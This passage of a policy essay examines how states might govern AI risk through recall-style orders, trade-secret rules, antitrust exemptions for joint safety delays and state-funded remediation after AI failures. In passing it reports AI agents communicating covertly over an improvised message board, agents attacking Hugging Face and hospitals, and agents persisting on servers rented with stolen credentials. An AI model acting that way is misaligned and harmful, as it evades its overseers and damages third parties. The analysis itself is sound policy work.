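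Repairs were still slow. Manufacturers had repaired about 12.5 million of 46 million recalled inflators, or 27%, by 2 December 2016, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Sets More Deadlines to Accelerate Takata Recalls*. The recall had doubled in size since the order, which explains some of the shortfall. But the monitor was still reporting on the recalls in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020), three years after the target for finishing the first three groups. Nobody can say how much slower the repairs would have been without the order, but its clearest achievement was to send scarce parts first to the cars most likely to kill someone.

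An AI agency could use the same approach if several developers' models shared a flaw. It could privately collect each developer's test results, rank the models by danger, and set deadlines for repairs, but let the developers find their own fixes.

### When a trade secret is property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. In the 1984 case, Monsanto argued that FIFRA took its property by letting the EPA disclose its data or use them to assess competitors' applications. The Supreme Court agreed that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property. Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters, defined a trade secret broadly as information used in a business that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. An owner loses the property right by publishing the secret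 or telling people who have no duty to keep it.

Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's property depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law told it | Is later use or disclosure by the EPA a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | FIFRA made no promise about confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose designated trade secrets or use them for competitors' applications | Yes, if it breaks that promise and arbitration does not make up the loss |
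| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could use or disclose the data on stated terms | No, if it keeps to those terms |

For data from the middle period, the EPA could take Monsanto's property even without showing the data to anyone. A trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors, and the owner loses that advantage if the EPA uses the secret to approve a competitor's product.

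Even where there was a taking, the justices would not stop the EPA from acting. Monsanto could instead claim compensation, first through arbitration and then from the government. The justices also accepted that helping competitors could serve the public by avoiding duplicate research and bringing products to market sooner. The Constitution therefore often lets the state make companies share secrets, but the state may have to ensure they are paid.

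The newest data were the easiest to rule on because Monsanto had chosen to submit them in return for permission to sell pesticides. American AI developers don't need permission to release a model, so the government has less to offer in exchange. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat the freedom to sell ordinary produce as a benefit that the government could trade for property. It distinguished Monsanto's case partly because pesticides are hazardous. A law requiring developers to disclose safety data before releasing a dangerous model would probably be closer to the pesticide case, but a demand for a complete training recipe would be much harder to justify.

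If Congress demanded a secret method that a developer had discovered before the law existed, the developer could argue that it had received nothing in return. Before collecting safety data, officials should decide how they may later use it. A promise of strict confidentiality might bring in reports sooner, but the government might then have to compensate the developer if officials gave a trade secret to a competitor.

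### Telling the state instead of a rival

A developer that learns of a fault in a competitor's model can immediately look for it in its own models, but the same information may also help it build a better product. A regulator has no product to improve, and it can compare reports from the whole industry. In June, Anthropic claimed that competing models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. An agency with test results from every developer could have checked that claim.

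Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, in some circumstances, access to a model and its source code. Article 78 of the 2024 text requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must guard it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These duties should make developers more willing to share information with regulators, but they would normally stop officials from passing one developer's secret method to another, even if that method would make the other's models safer.

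In the United States, federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority. FIFRA, the federal pesticide law, opens most health and safety data to people who request them, but the EPA may not give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the company that submitted them consents. An AI law could similarly restrict disclosure to developers in rival countries, although it would be hard to keep information from them once many people at home had it.

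Agencies can also leak secrets. If one office held secrets from every developer, it might be easier to steal from than the developers themselves. An evaluator working inside a company reduces this risk because she can inspect a model there and send out only her conclusions. She may also notice problems that the company wouldn't have thought to report. But the company may control what she can publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. And if she later works inside a competitor, she can't forget what she learned at the first company. The same problem kept the generic makers' operations staff out of the Xyrem talks.

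The best arrangement is probably for an agency to warn developers about hazards without revealing the proprietary information behind the warnings. An evaluator at OpenAI could have told the agency that AI agents were using an improvised message board. The agency could then have told every developer to check for hidden communication between agents, without naming OpenAI or describing its systems. Developers would send incident reports and test results to the agency and give trusted evaluators access to their models, but competitors would receive only the warnings they needed, not model weights. Safety methods are harder to share this way, because a competitor can't use a method without learning how it works.

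### A safety method that also makes models more capable

Some safety methods also make models better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as safety research, and it later helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A developer that made a similar discovery today might keep it secret.

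Suppose one of four developers finds a method that reduces the danger from any given model by 40% and also makes models better at long tasks. The state wants the other three to adopt it. They would gladly do so because it would improve their products, but the discoverer would resist sharing it. If the method only added safety, the discoverer would lose little by sharing it, but the state might have to force the others to use it.

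The price companies pay for this method also affects whether later discoveries are disclosed. Suppose the method cost $100 million to develop and the discoverer expects it to earn $1 billion in extra profit while it stays secret. If the four companies split the development cost equally, the discoverer gets back $75 million and may lose most of the $1 billion. The next company to find such a method would have good reason to hide its safety benefits and call it ordinary product research.

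Paying for the lost profit would remove that incentive, but the three competitors may not gain enough to cover it, because competition would pass some of the benefit to their customers. The public also gets a safety benefit that no competitor can sell, so the state could reasonably pay the difference. A royalty on revenue, like the one on each aircraft, would avoid some of the guesswork. The competitors should get the method at once, and an arbitrator should set the price.

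But sharing the method may not make the public safer. Each competitor's models would be 40% less dangerous at their present level of capability, but they would also become more capable. If the extra capability made them more than two-thirds more dangerous, the risk would rise, because 60% of 1.67 is about 1. The method would also bring the competitors closer to the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind.

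An evaluator who has seen the discoverer's models with and without the method could help estimate its effects on safety and capability. If the gain in capability is small, the state should compel a licence. If it is large, the state could leave the method secret and require every developer to reach the same level of safety in its own way, as the law now allows generic drug makers to do. The discoverer might then lobby for a standard that only its own method could meet, as Jazz did when it insisted on a single pharmacy. To limit that advantage, the law could let competitors that still can't meet the standard after six months demand a licence at an arbitrated price, if they agree to delay using the method in a more capable model.

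## Competition law and joint safety measures

A company that hands over test data because a law requires it faces little risk under competition law. But rivals that agree to delay a product may be breaking competition law, even if the delay makes the product safer. In September 2026, AI developers asked for an exemption that would let them slow down together, and four of their customers sued, claiming that the developers had already agreed to do so.

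### Why a joint delay looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute since 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Anthropic could therefore decide alone to postpone its training run in November without breaking section 1. If it and OpenAI had promised each other to wait, that agreement would have been open to challenge.

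Judges use two tests. They treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal in themselves (*per se*) and won't hear evidence of their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the choice of test would decide whether an agreement to slow development survived in court.

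A joint delay looks like a limit on output because customers get fewer or weaker new models than competition would have given them. It can also be profitable. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep up with one another. If they all wait six months, each may save up to $5 billion, while its subscribers keep paying because no rival offers anything better. Developers might sign the same agreement whether they feared for safety or only wanted the profit, so a judge could not determine their motive from the text.

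Good motives have done little to protect joint action from US competition law. In 1978 a professional society defended its rule against competitive bidding by engineers before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court answered that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition is itself unreasonable. In 1990 it condemned a boycott by Washington lawyers who represented poor defendants and wanted higher fees, although better pay might have improved the representation those clients received.

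A joint delay may be illegal even under the rule of reason. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that public safety justifications fare badly under that test because judges look for effects on competition. In the four-firm example, a judge might ignore the harm to the public, which is most of the total harm. Developers could argue that safety is part of a product's quality, but that argument works better for a flaw that harms the user than for a swarm of agents that attacks someone who doesn't use the product.

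Telling a rival about a security flaw is different from agreeing with it on when to release products. Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on Google's Gemini and tells Google. Google fixes the flaw, both products improve, and the two companies compete as before. If they also agree that neither will release its next model before March, they have limited competition on release timing, one of the main things they compete on. A legal analysis on Mondaq makes roughly the same distinction. It puts vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques on the safer side, and release timing and training investment on the riskier side.

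Some cases fall in between. A developer that shares test results for an unreleased model also reveals something about when the model will be ready. A promise not to release a model until it passes a common test also delays the release if the test takes three months.

### The request and the lawsuit

Amodei raised the legal problem in his September essay, asking the government to mediate between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had made a larger request, approaching both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

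OpenAI did not want to wait for an exemption or legislation. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes Altman's reply that the companies could begin without either. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

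On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly and that customers got less for their money as a result. They want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times their proven loss. If 50 million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for six months, the loss would be $300 million and the award $900 million. Under federal antitrust law, plaintiffs can collect the whole award from any one defendant.

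The plaintiffs have no leaked documents. As Stan explains, they rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' approving posts the same day as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that they say the coordination started with a July statement about the pressure not to slow down alone.

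The plaintiffs don't claim that the danger is invented. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control safety. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs will have trouble proving an agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" is a vague acceptance, and Altman's clearest promise was to admit outside evaluators, which does not limit output. Google and Anthropic both released new models in the following weeks. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more, depending on what the companies discussed in those weeks.

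Plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that another federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed consumers' claim that Google's default search deals had held back innovation. The consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers who say they missed out on a better chatbot face the same difficulty.

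The reported disputes have so far been procedural. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported that SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies. That ruling did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything.

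The same four companies and Meta now face a lawsuit with the opposite aim. On 12 November, nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026).

### What the enforcers said

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, was suspicious of the companies' request. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that established companies would use both to keep competitors out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous and unvetted products.

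Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, also thought the current framework was enough, but he offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq reports all four responses.

Kanter also said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. That is truer of faults like the one behind the Hugging Face attack than of the use of AI to build better AI.

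The Justice Department is considering guidance on AI safety. In February it had already joined the FTC in asking for comments on how to replace their general guidelines for collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000 and were withdrawn in December 2024. The department said the withdrawal had left businesses without guidance in an important area. In mid-November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still wanted new guidance, and hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption.

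### What the fear of lawsuits prevents

The best evidence that antitrust law deters useful cooperation concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Chinese developers have used deceptive accounts to distil American models and then published the resulting models' weights. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that this had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He said that antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and had kept them from discussing countermeasures at all.

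Just Security describes other measures the companies might want to take together. They could give a powerful new model only to trusted partners at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But a distiller needs access to only one model, so if three companies have similar models and one sells to everybody, the other two achieve little by holding back. Companies might also want to give the government more than the 30 days of testing that a recent executive order asks for, and each may fear losing customers if it does so alone.

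Fear of antitrust liability affects researchers as well as executives. A safety researcher who finds a flaw may have to wait for a slow legal review before telling her counterpart at another company. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, perhaps because sharing unreleased ones seemed legally risky.

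This evidence comes mostly from people who favour more legal protection. Meserole runs the developers' association, and the Just Security article recommends legislation that its writers helped develop. Legal risk is also a convenient excuse for a developer that doesn't want to help a rival. Some cooperation has gone ahead. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying. Antitrust law probably slows and narrows information sharing more than it stops it, but it could be a real obstacle to a joint delay.

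### What an exemption could shelter

Opponents of an exemption can point to *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). One of the Chamber's experts wrote of "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. As aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel*, a developer that helps choose a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes it.

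Talks about safety could also turn into talks about business, even if no one mentions prices. People who meet every week to discuss when a model will be safe enough to release will learn one another's release plans, and each can then compete less hard if no rival is close to a release. A later investigator would have trouble separating the safety reasons for a delay from the commercial ones, because the same people would have had both in mind.

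This risk is greatest when an exemption covers any agreement with a safety purpose. It is much smaller when the exemption covers only the exchange of data about stolen accounts or descriptions of jailbreaks, since a cartel would gain little from either.

### Five ways for the state to respond

The table runs from the least commitment by the state to the most.

| Option | Who decides | What it protects | What record it leaves |
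|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law with business review letters | Companies propose a plan, and the Justice Department says whether it would currently object | The plan described in the letter, but only from the department | The request and the reply, which the department normally publishes |
| Guidance | The Justice Department and the FTC | Listed kinds of cooperation, but only from those agencies | The guidance, but not necessarily any record of what companies discuss |
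| Statutory safe harbour | Congress sets limits, and companies decide whether to cooperate within them | Cooperation within the limits, including from private lawsuits | Whatever the statute requires, such as notice of a joint delay |
| Agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Officials sponsor and approve an agreement, and companies decide whether to join | Actions that the agreement covers, including from private lawsuits | Transcripts of meetings, and files open to inspection |
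| Direct mandate | Congress, or an agency under its authority | Doing what the law requires | A published rule and records of compliance |

Woodward's offer of a meeting fits the first option. A business review letter would suit a planned project, such as a shared test for biological risks, but getting one often takes months. Companies can also register a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Judges must then apply the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, which would be $300 million instead of $900 million in the example above. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses tied to specific dangers, under a public process with a time limit.

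Guidance has a good precedent in cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies were holding back warnings about hackers because their lawyers feared antitrust claims. The agencies stated that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as the signature of an attack, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement did not cover prices, output or business plans, so a similar one for AI could cover jailbreaks and escaped agents but would not settle whether rivals may agree on a release date. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and agencies can withdraw it, as they did with the 2000 guidelines. Congress put similar protection for cybersecurity into law in December 2015.

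The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill of 23 July 2026, would do the same for AI. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it with two House members, one from each party. It lists six kinds of risk, including distillation by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and dangerous self-improvement. The bill would allow companies to share information about these risks, assist one another, and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models.

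The companies would have to tell the Justice Department before a joint delay, and the department could ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the danger. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. Proving that this was their only purpose could be difficult, because a joint delay nearly always saves money too. A plaintiff who found one email about the savings could argue that the companies had lost their protection. But without that requirement, the bill would come much closer to protecting a cartel.

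The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that developers using a safe harbour be required to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. The institute wants to offset the loss of competition among the leading developers with more competition below them. It also wants an alternative to Chinese open-weight models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company's staff used a Chinese model on their own servers to help analyse the attack, because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked their requests.

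This trade would give the public something in return for the exemption, but it ties sharing safety warnings to publishing weights, which is a separate decision. A developer that thinks publishing weights is dangerous might stay out of the safe harbour and share fewer warnings. Nobody can recall published weights if evaluators turn out to have missed a dangerous ability. The institute concedes that few models would be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and harmless to the developers' own business.

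In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose structured, supervised safety talks among the developers as a stopgap until Washington has better leadership. Supervision makes it harder for companies to stray into business matters, and it doesn't have to come with immunity.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a legal defence for actions they take under government-supervised agreements. The president, or an official with delegated power, must first find a possible direct threat to national defence, which includes the protection of critical infrastructure. The Attorney General must consult the FTC's chairman and find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials chair the meetings and have transcripts made. Companies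 must keep their records for five years and let the Attorney General and the FTC inspect them. The agreement also expires after five years unless the government renews it. To use the defence, a company that is sued must prove that it kept to the agreement's terms.

In 2020, FEMA used section 708 for an agreement meant to get more medical supplies to hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using the same power to slow a product down would be new, and opponents would probably challenge it. Such a use would also need the support of an administration whose president has rejected a slowdown.

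### Permission and obligation

A direct mandate removes most of the antitrust problem because developers don't need an agreement with each other. If Congress requires every developer to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, each company can comply without a promise from its rivals, and a judge would not treat obedience to a specific federal law as an illegal conspiracy. Companies may also jointly lobby for such a law, since antitrust law generally protects petitions to the government. State law can offer similar protection, but if a state lets companies help set the rule, its officials must actively supervise them. A compulsory industry body needs a government agency above it because of the same concern about private control.

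An exemption from competition law allows companies to coordinate but does not require them to. In the four-firm example, each firm would still release on time if a joint delay became legal and nothing else changed. If the exemption also let the firms sign enforceable contracts, they might agree on a delay that benefited them all, but not on one that mainly benefited the public. A mandate could require either kind of delay, and it would also bind a developer that refused to join the talks.

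The drawback of a mandate is that officials choose the rule, and a bad choice binds everyone. Companies may also know sooner than an agency that a new danger requires a pause, so there is reason to keep a narrow safe harbour or section 708 for emergencies even if Congress passes a mandate. For routine pacing, a mandate is better because officials answer to the people who bear most of the risk. Competition law would still apply to anything the companies agreed to beyond the mandate. If they thought 60 days was too short, they could ask the agency for 90, but agreeing on 90 among themselves would risk breaking the law.

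## State-funded remediation

Remediation means repairing or removing a hazard that already exists, whereas compensation pays victims for their losses and can leave the hazard in place. If an escaped AI agent has already broken into a hospital's computers, somebody has to clean them, and a law that makes every developer wait won't do that. The company responsible may be bankrupt, abroad or unknown.

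A state can fund remediation in three ways. General taxation provides money quickly, but takes it from people who neither caused the hazard nor profited from it. A levy on the industry avoids this, but careful companies have to pay as well as careless ones. The state can also pay first and recover the money later from those responsible. This is the fairest method when it works, but it can take years of litigation and fails if nobody solvent is left to sue. The United States uses all three methods to clean up toxic waste, and England uses them to repair flats with unsafe cladding.

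### How Superfund makes polluters pay

In the late 1970s, residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, learned that chemicals from an old industrial dump were seeping into their homes. Congress responded in 1980 with a law known as Superfund, after the trust fund it created. The EPA can use the fund to clean up a site and then bill those responsible, or it can order them to do the work.

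If the danger is immediate, the EPA can act at once. Officials call this a "removal", although SEJ, an association of environmental journalists, notes that the job is rarely as simple as the word suggests. For long-term work, the EPA first inspects sites, scores the danger, and puts the worst on its National Priorities List. Only listed sites qualify for long-term clean-up paid for by the fund.

The agency then looks for someone to pay. The law makes four groups responsible: current owners and operators of the site, those who owned or operated it at the time of the dumping, companies that arranged to dispose of waste there, and hauliers who chose the site. Their liability is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove they were careless, and it covers waste dumped before 1980. It is also usually joint and several, so any one of them may have to pay for the whole clean-up if the damage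 can't be divided among them.

Suppose four companies dumped equal amounts of the same waste, the clean-up costs $40 million, and two of the companies have since dissolved. The dissolved companies' share, called the orphan share, is $20 million. If each company owed only its own part, the two survivors would pay $10 million each and the fund would pay the rest. Under joint and several liability, the EPA can demand all $40 million from one survivor, which can then sue the other for half, so the survivors, rather than the fund, pay the orphan share.

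Superfund pays an orphan share mainly when no solvent company remains, when the EPA absorbs some of it to reach a settlement, or when a court finds that the harm can be divided among the parties. At a pesticide depot in Arvin, California, the operator had gone out of business, and two railway companies owned part of the land. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the railways owed only 9% of the cost and that Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals, was not liable. The public had to cover nearly all of the rest.

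A company that thinks a clean-up order is wrong can't ask a judge to review it first. It can obey and then seek repayment from the fund, or refuse and wait for the EPA to sue. If it refuses without good reason, it risks daily fines and damages of up to three times what the fund spends because of the refusal. On a $10 million clean-up, the damages could reach $30 million, and one federal appeals court has held that the company must repay the $10 million as well. General Electric argued that this pressure denied companies due process, but lost on appeal in 2010.

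These threats let the EPA save the fund for sites where nobody else will pay. Under its "enforcement first" approach, the agency pursues private parties before it starts a clean-up with public money (EPA, 2025). But such broad liability produces a lot of litigation, because each company that receives a bill has reason to sue others. A 1992 RAND study found that insurers spent 88% of their Superfund outlays in the late 1980s on lawyers and other transaction costs, compared with 21% for five large industrial companies.

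### Twenty-six years without the tax

When none of a site's polluters survive, there is no one to sue for the cleanup, so Congress financed the Superfund trust fund with taxes on crude oil, chemicals and corporate profits. These taxes expired at the end of 1995. Companies still had to clean up their own sites, but the fund shrank, and by 2004 nearly all of its new money came from general tax revenue.

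After inflation, the Superfund programme's annual appropriation fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013. The EPA finished building clean-up works at 85 sites in 1999 and at 14 in 2013. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the numbers of sites joining and leaving the priorities list also generally declined over this period. Clean-up slowed partly because of the lack of money and partly because the remaining sites tended to be more complicated.

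Congress brought back a tax on chemicals in 2022 and one on petroleum in 2023. Inside Climate News' *New Jersey Leads the Nation in Superfund Sites* reports that the restored taxes raised about $1.2 billion in 2024, less than half the forecast, and $1.6 billion in 2025, 26% below the original projection. Legislators had meant this money to supplement the annual appropriation, but they cut the 2024 appropriation by $744.5 million, according to the EPA, and the agency used tax receipts to restore its clean-up budgets to the previous year's level. The taxes on polluters therefore mostly replaced general tax revenue and funded few extra clean-ups that year.

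Uncertain funding also makes planning difficult. An EPA spokesman told E&E News, in *Superfund tax shortfall*, that the agency could not say for certain what funding it would have the next year. In February 2026 Republicans introduced a bill to cut the petroleum tax, although the Trump administration wanted the programme to be funded entirely by Superfund taxes.

The priorities list had 1,340 active sites in March 2025 and, according to EPA's *Superfund Solutions Initiative*, still had more than 1,340 in June 2026. In August the agency removed six sites and parts of two others, according to NGWA's *EPA finalizes deletion of six full sites and two partial sites* (2026).

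### Unsafe cladding in England

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels with a plastic core, and inspectors later found dangerous cladding on thousands of other blocks. Flat owners in England usually hold a long lease from a separate landlord who owns the building, and many leases let the landlord pass repair bills on to them. Landlords, developers, manufacturers and flat owners could all argue that someone else should pay.

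The government first pressed private landlords to replace Grenfell-type panels without charging residents. Many didn't, and in 2019 the government agreed to pay. From 2020 it also funded the removal of other dangerous cladding from tall blocks.

The government then turned to the developers. Under a contract it published in 2023, a developer promises to fix life-threatening fire defects in blocks over 11 metres tall that it built or refurbished in the previous 30 years, and to refund public money already spent on them. Under the Responsible Actors Scheme, which began that July, the government can bar an eligible company from major development and from getting building control approval if it refuses to sign or breaks the contract. *Developer remediation contract data release 30 April 2026* (2026) lists 53 signatories. It leaves out the data of one developer that has gone into administration,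 a form of insolvency, which shows how an orphan share can appear even after a company has promised to pay.

A levy on new homes took effect on 1 October 2026, more than nine years after the fire. Macfarlanes' *Building Safety* (2026) explains that the levy applies to projects of at least ten homes, and that a developer who doesn't pay can't get the certificate needed to complete the building. This makes the levy easy to enforce, but companies that never used dangerous cladding also have to pay it.

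The housing ministry's monthly release *Building Safety Remediation* (MHCLG, 2026) puts the total cost of the works at £11.8 billion to £22.7 billion, with a central estimate of £15.1 billion. The ministry expects to have £9.2 billion: £5.2 billion from general taxation, £3.4 billion from the levy and £0.7 billion in refunds from developers. That would cover the central estimate of £8.9 billion for the government's own programmes but fall £6 billion short of the high estimate. The ministry intends to adjust the levy to match, so future builders carry much of the risk of an overrun. Taxpayers would bear about a third of the total cost at the central estimate of £15.1 billion.

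By the end of July 2026, contractors had finished work on 1,833 (39%) of the 4,697 buildings the ministry was monitoring. They had not started on another 2,146, which contain about 104,000 homes. Progress varies widely between programmes, some of which overlap.

| Programme | Began | Buildings | Work finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenfell-type cladding on tall blocks | 2018 | 516 | 93% |
| Building Safety Fund, for other cladding on tall blocks | 2020 | 639 | 76% |
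| Developers' contract | 2023 | 2,621 | 23% |
| Cladding Safety Scheme, for blocks over 11 metres | 2023 | 1,438 | 9% |

The older programmes have predictably finished more, so it is more useful to compare the two from 2023. Of those, the developers' programme is ahead of the government-funded one. This is only weak evidence that developers work faster, because the government scheme is still taking in new buildings, but public money clearly has not been enough to make the repairs quick.

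*Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?* (Apps, 2026) gives several reasons for the delay. Most buildings are caught in legal fights over who pays and how much work is necessary, and Apps cites an estimate of £1.2 billion in claims across more than 100 court cases. Developers insist on fixing only what threatens life, while building owners want the block to meet the regulations in force when they bought it. Government money covers cladding but not the other fire defects that workers often find behind it, so someone must still pay to fix those. Even when everyone agrees, a shortage of façade engineers and scaffolders slows the work.

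Apps's latest figure of 1,878 finished buildings is 45 higher than the ministry's end-July count, which suggests that about 22 buildings are finished each month. The government's claim of over 470 completions since it published its acceleration plan in December 2024 implies a similar pace. At 22 a month, the unfinished buildings already identified would take about 11 years. If the ministry is right that 5,900 to 7,400 buildings had or have unsafe cladding, fixing them all would take 15 to 21 years. Apps estimates that the work will take about three decades at the current rate, but he seems to have treated two months of progress as three months'.

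### A bill that would let public bodies do the work

The government introduced the Building Safety (Remediation of Unsafe Cladding etc) Bill on 14 October 2026. Whoever is responsible for repairing a block would have 12 months after the bill becomes law to assess the outside walls, and 15 months to publish a plan for any repairs. An owner who failed to carry out the repairs and had no reasonable excuse could face two years in prison or a penalty of up to £500,000. A company that obstructed the work could pay up to 5% of its worldwide revenue, according to HCR Law's *The New Building Safety Bill* (2026).

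The repairs have no fixed deadline. The government had promised to require landlords of the tallest blocks to finish by the end of 2029 and others by the end of 2031. Gowling WLG's *Remediation Bill* (2026) points out that the bill omits both dates and calls for work "as soon as reasonably practicable". That wording allows for delays such as a shortage of scaffolders, but owners could also dispute its meaning in court. The government still expects every building over 11 metres with unsafe cladding to be safe or have a completion date by the end of 2029, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), a reprint of its announcement.

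If an owner still fails to act, a local authority or Homes England, the national housing agency, could ask a tribunal for a "remediation management order" and do the work itself. The tribunal would have to find that the owner had broken a legal duty and that an order was "just and convenient". Existing government schemes would fund the eligible works. The owner would pay the management and legal costs and repay any extra building costs, with interest. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Remediation Bill* (2026) warns that the power will be useful only if public bodies have the money, experts and staff to take over stalled projects.

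The government expects this power to help about 3,000 residents. Even if only one person lived in each of the 104,000 homes where work has not started, 3,000 would be less than 3% of the residents. Apps thinks ministers designed the bill for owners who could act but won't, and that most delays have other causes. The new duty also excludes buildings under the developers' contract, on the grounds that equivalent obligations already apply.

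Ministers have also proposed making manufacturers of cladding and insulation contribute, according to MHCLG's *More people protected as government acts to make more homes safe* (2026). The law has allowed claims against these companies since 2022, but hardly anyone has brought one, because it is difficult to prove that a particular product was defective and made a building unsafe. The committee examining the bill was due to report by 8 December.

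### What a state could repair after an AI failure

Tran (2026) observes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that scholars have studied how to prevent AI harms far more than how to deal with them afterwards. Some of the damage would be familiar to American officials, who already clean private computers after ordinary hacking. In 2021 the FBI got a judge's permission to delete, without first asking the owners, back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of companies' email servers. In January 2025 it announced that it had removed Chinese spying software from about 4,200 American computers, using a self-delete command built into the software.

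A state could do the same after an AI agent broke into other people's systems, but it would be harder. Agents can change their methods when they meet resistance, and they may not have a self-delete command. The state could also pay specialists to help victims who can't afford them, such as small hospitals and town councils.

Cleaning a computer does not fix the flaw that let the intruder in. The FBI's 2021 operation left the email servers unpatched, so the owners still had to install the update. Much of the world's software relies on free components that volunteers maintain. When researchers found a severe flaw in one of these, Log4j, in December 2021, companies everywhere had to find and replace the vulnerable copies. Governments can pay engineers to fix such software, but that doesn't ensure that every user installs the fix.

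Some AI agents might keep running on servers that they rent with stolen passwords or money after their developer has gone bankrupt. Shutting them down would cost little compared with decontaminating land. The state would mainly need the legal power to make hosting companies close the accounts, and somebody who understood how the agents worked. It should therefore keep the developer's engineers on the payroll for a few weeks, even if creditors object.

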